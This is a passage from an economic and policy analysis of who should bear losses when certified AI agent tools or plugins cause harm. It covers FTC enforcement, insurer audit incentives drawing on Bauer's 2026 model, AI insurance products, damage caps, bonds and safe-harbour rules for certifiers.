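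Regulators can act even when individual victims cannot. In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual re-checks it promised. The settlement came to about $200 per missed check, which may be less than the checks would have cost. A certifier would not spend an extra $400 on each review to avoid penalties of that size.

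### What courts have yet to decide about agent tools

No court appears to have ruled on who pays when an approved tool causes an agent to do harm. Section 230 may protect a directory that lists a third party's skill, but its protection is less clear for a company whose own model chose the skill and carried out its instructions. Blame may also be hard to divide. If an agent combines a backup skill with a debugging skill and publishes the user's passwords, each skill's developer can blame the other developer or the agent.

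A victim will often struggle to prove their case, because a remote server's author can change the code and delete the logs before the victim knows anything is missing. Agent makers could help by recording which version of each tool ran and what data it received. Without such records, even a liability rule that favors victims would leave the certifier with a small share of the loss.

### Insurers as certifiers

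An insurer that covers losses from agent tools has the same motive to test them that led fire insurers to found the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories. It can also learn from many customers' claims and charge less to cover safer tools.

However, policies have payout limits. If an insurer pays at most $50,000 of a $200,000 loss, it bears a quarter of the loss, which is just enough for the $400 review to break even. With a lower limit, it would skip the review. An insurer can also protect itself by raising its prices or refusing to cover outside tools. And one hijacked plugin could cause thousands of customers to file claims at once, which gives the insurer a reason to exclude that risk instead of studying it.

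*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models an insurer's decision to audit its customers. The customers are professional firms, such as radiology groups, that use AI and promise to compensate clients if they fail to catch its errors. The insurer can audit a firm to find out whether it is good at catching errors, but an insurer acting alone chooses not to.

A simplified example shows why an insurer may have no reason to audit. Suppose good firms cause an average of $1,000 in claims a year, and the average for the whole profession is $3,000. An insurer that sets one price for the profession charges $3,000. In the model, only good firms end up buying cover, so the insurer collects $2,000 more from each than it expects to pay out. An audit would reveal that a firm is good and lower its price to $1,000, so the insurer would lose that $2,000 and pay for the audit as well. If the insurer instead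 based its price on the firms that buy cover, it would already charge $1,000, and an audit would only add to its costs.

The good firm and clients who want to tell good firms from bad would both gain from the audit. With the model's illustrative numbers, the best level of auditing for the insurer and firm together is low but above zero, and it is somewhat higher when clients' gains are included. Bauer also finds that raising the insurance limit without auditing does not widen the range of jobs over which any one guarantee separates good firms from bad. Similarly, buyers would learn little from a plugin company's $10 million policy unless they knew what the insurer had inspected.

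Bauer's model is about professional firms, and it leaves out the strongest reason for an insurer to test agent tools, which is to get their flaws fixed. In the model, an audit reveals how good a firm is but does not lead the firm to fix anything. An insurer that found a security hole in a plugin and made its author repair it would pay fewer claims. Bauer's result is more persuasive for tests that only separate good authors from bad ones. For those, he suggests standards that would make the insurer's checks visible, so firms could pay for them and show clients the result.

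Bauer reports that in 2026 some organisations could buy dedicated AI insurance with limits of $10 million or more, but exclusions for generative AI began to appear in general liability policies that January. A company that assumes its ordinary policy covers its agents may therefore be wrong.

Sellers of dedicated AI cover usually want to examine the AI first. Munich Re, which has insured AI performance since 2018, has its own specialists assess the model. Armilla, which launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025, tests a model and pays if its performance later falls well below the tested level. AIUC ties its insurance to AIUC-1 certification. These checks focus on the model or agent, so a buyer should ask whether the policy covers losses caused by a plugin installed after the assessment.

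### Whether liability would drive out small authors

Heavy liability could leave users with fewer certified tools. Even after the extra review, a certifier that bore the whole loss would expect to pay $400 per plugin for the 0.2% of cases it misses, and it would add this to its fee. It might also accept plugins only from well-known companies, since it could not recover anything from a hobbyist. Careful testing firms could quit the market, leaving it to firms with few assets, which have less to lose from a lawsuit.

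Europe's experience after PIP gives some support to this worry. A 2017 law imposed stricter requirements on notified bodies, including surprise audits of manufacturers at least once every five years. Too few notified bodies qualified in time to handle the work, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028. The shortage came from regulation rather than lawsuits, but it shows that certification can become scarce when its requirements rise quickly.

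A cap on damages can reduce the certifier's liability costs without removing its incentive to review tools carefully. In the example, a cap of $50,000 per loss would lower the certifier's expected payments after the extra review from $400 to $100, but leave it just enough at stake to do the review. A cap as low as $100 would remove nearly all of the incentive. German law caps company auditors' liability for ordinary negligence, with a limit of €16 million for the audit of a listed company.

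Bonds help when a tool's author could not otherwise pay for the harm it does. The author deposits money, gets it back after a period without valid claims, and loses it if the tool does harm. If money earns 5% a year, a $500 deposit costs an honest author $25 a year in lost interest. But deterring a thief who expects to steal $100,000 and has an even chance of being caught would take a $200,000 bond, which would cost an honest author $10,000 a year. Bonds are therefore more useful against carelessness than theft. For free tools, a sponsor or foundation might have to provide the bond.

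A safe harbour protects a certifier from liability if it has followed a specified procedure. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognised security framework a defence against some data-breach claims. A similar rule for agent tools could require certain scans, a human check of every flagged tool that handles money or passwords, and prompt revocation. Certifiers would still have a reason to do the extra review, but they would not have to pay for attacks that a careful tester would miss.

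The required tests would need frequent updates, because attackers would design their tools to pass them. A certifier should also lose its protection from liability when it ignores a warning in its own results. Otherwise a certifier in TÜV's position could defend itself by showing that it had completed every scheduled inspection.
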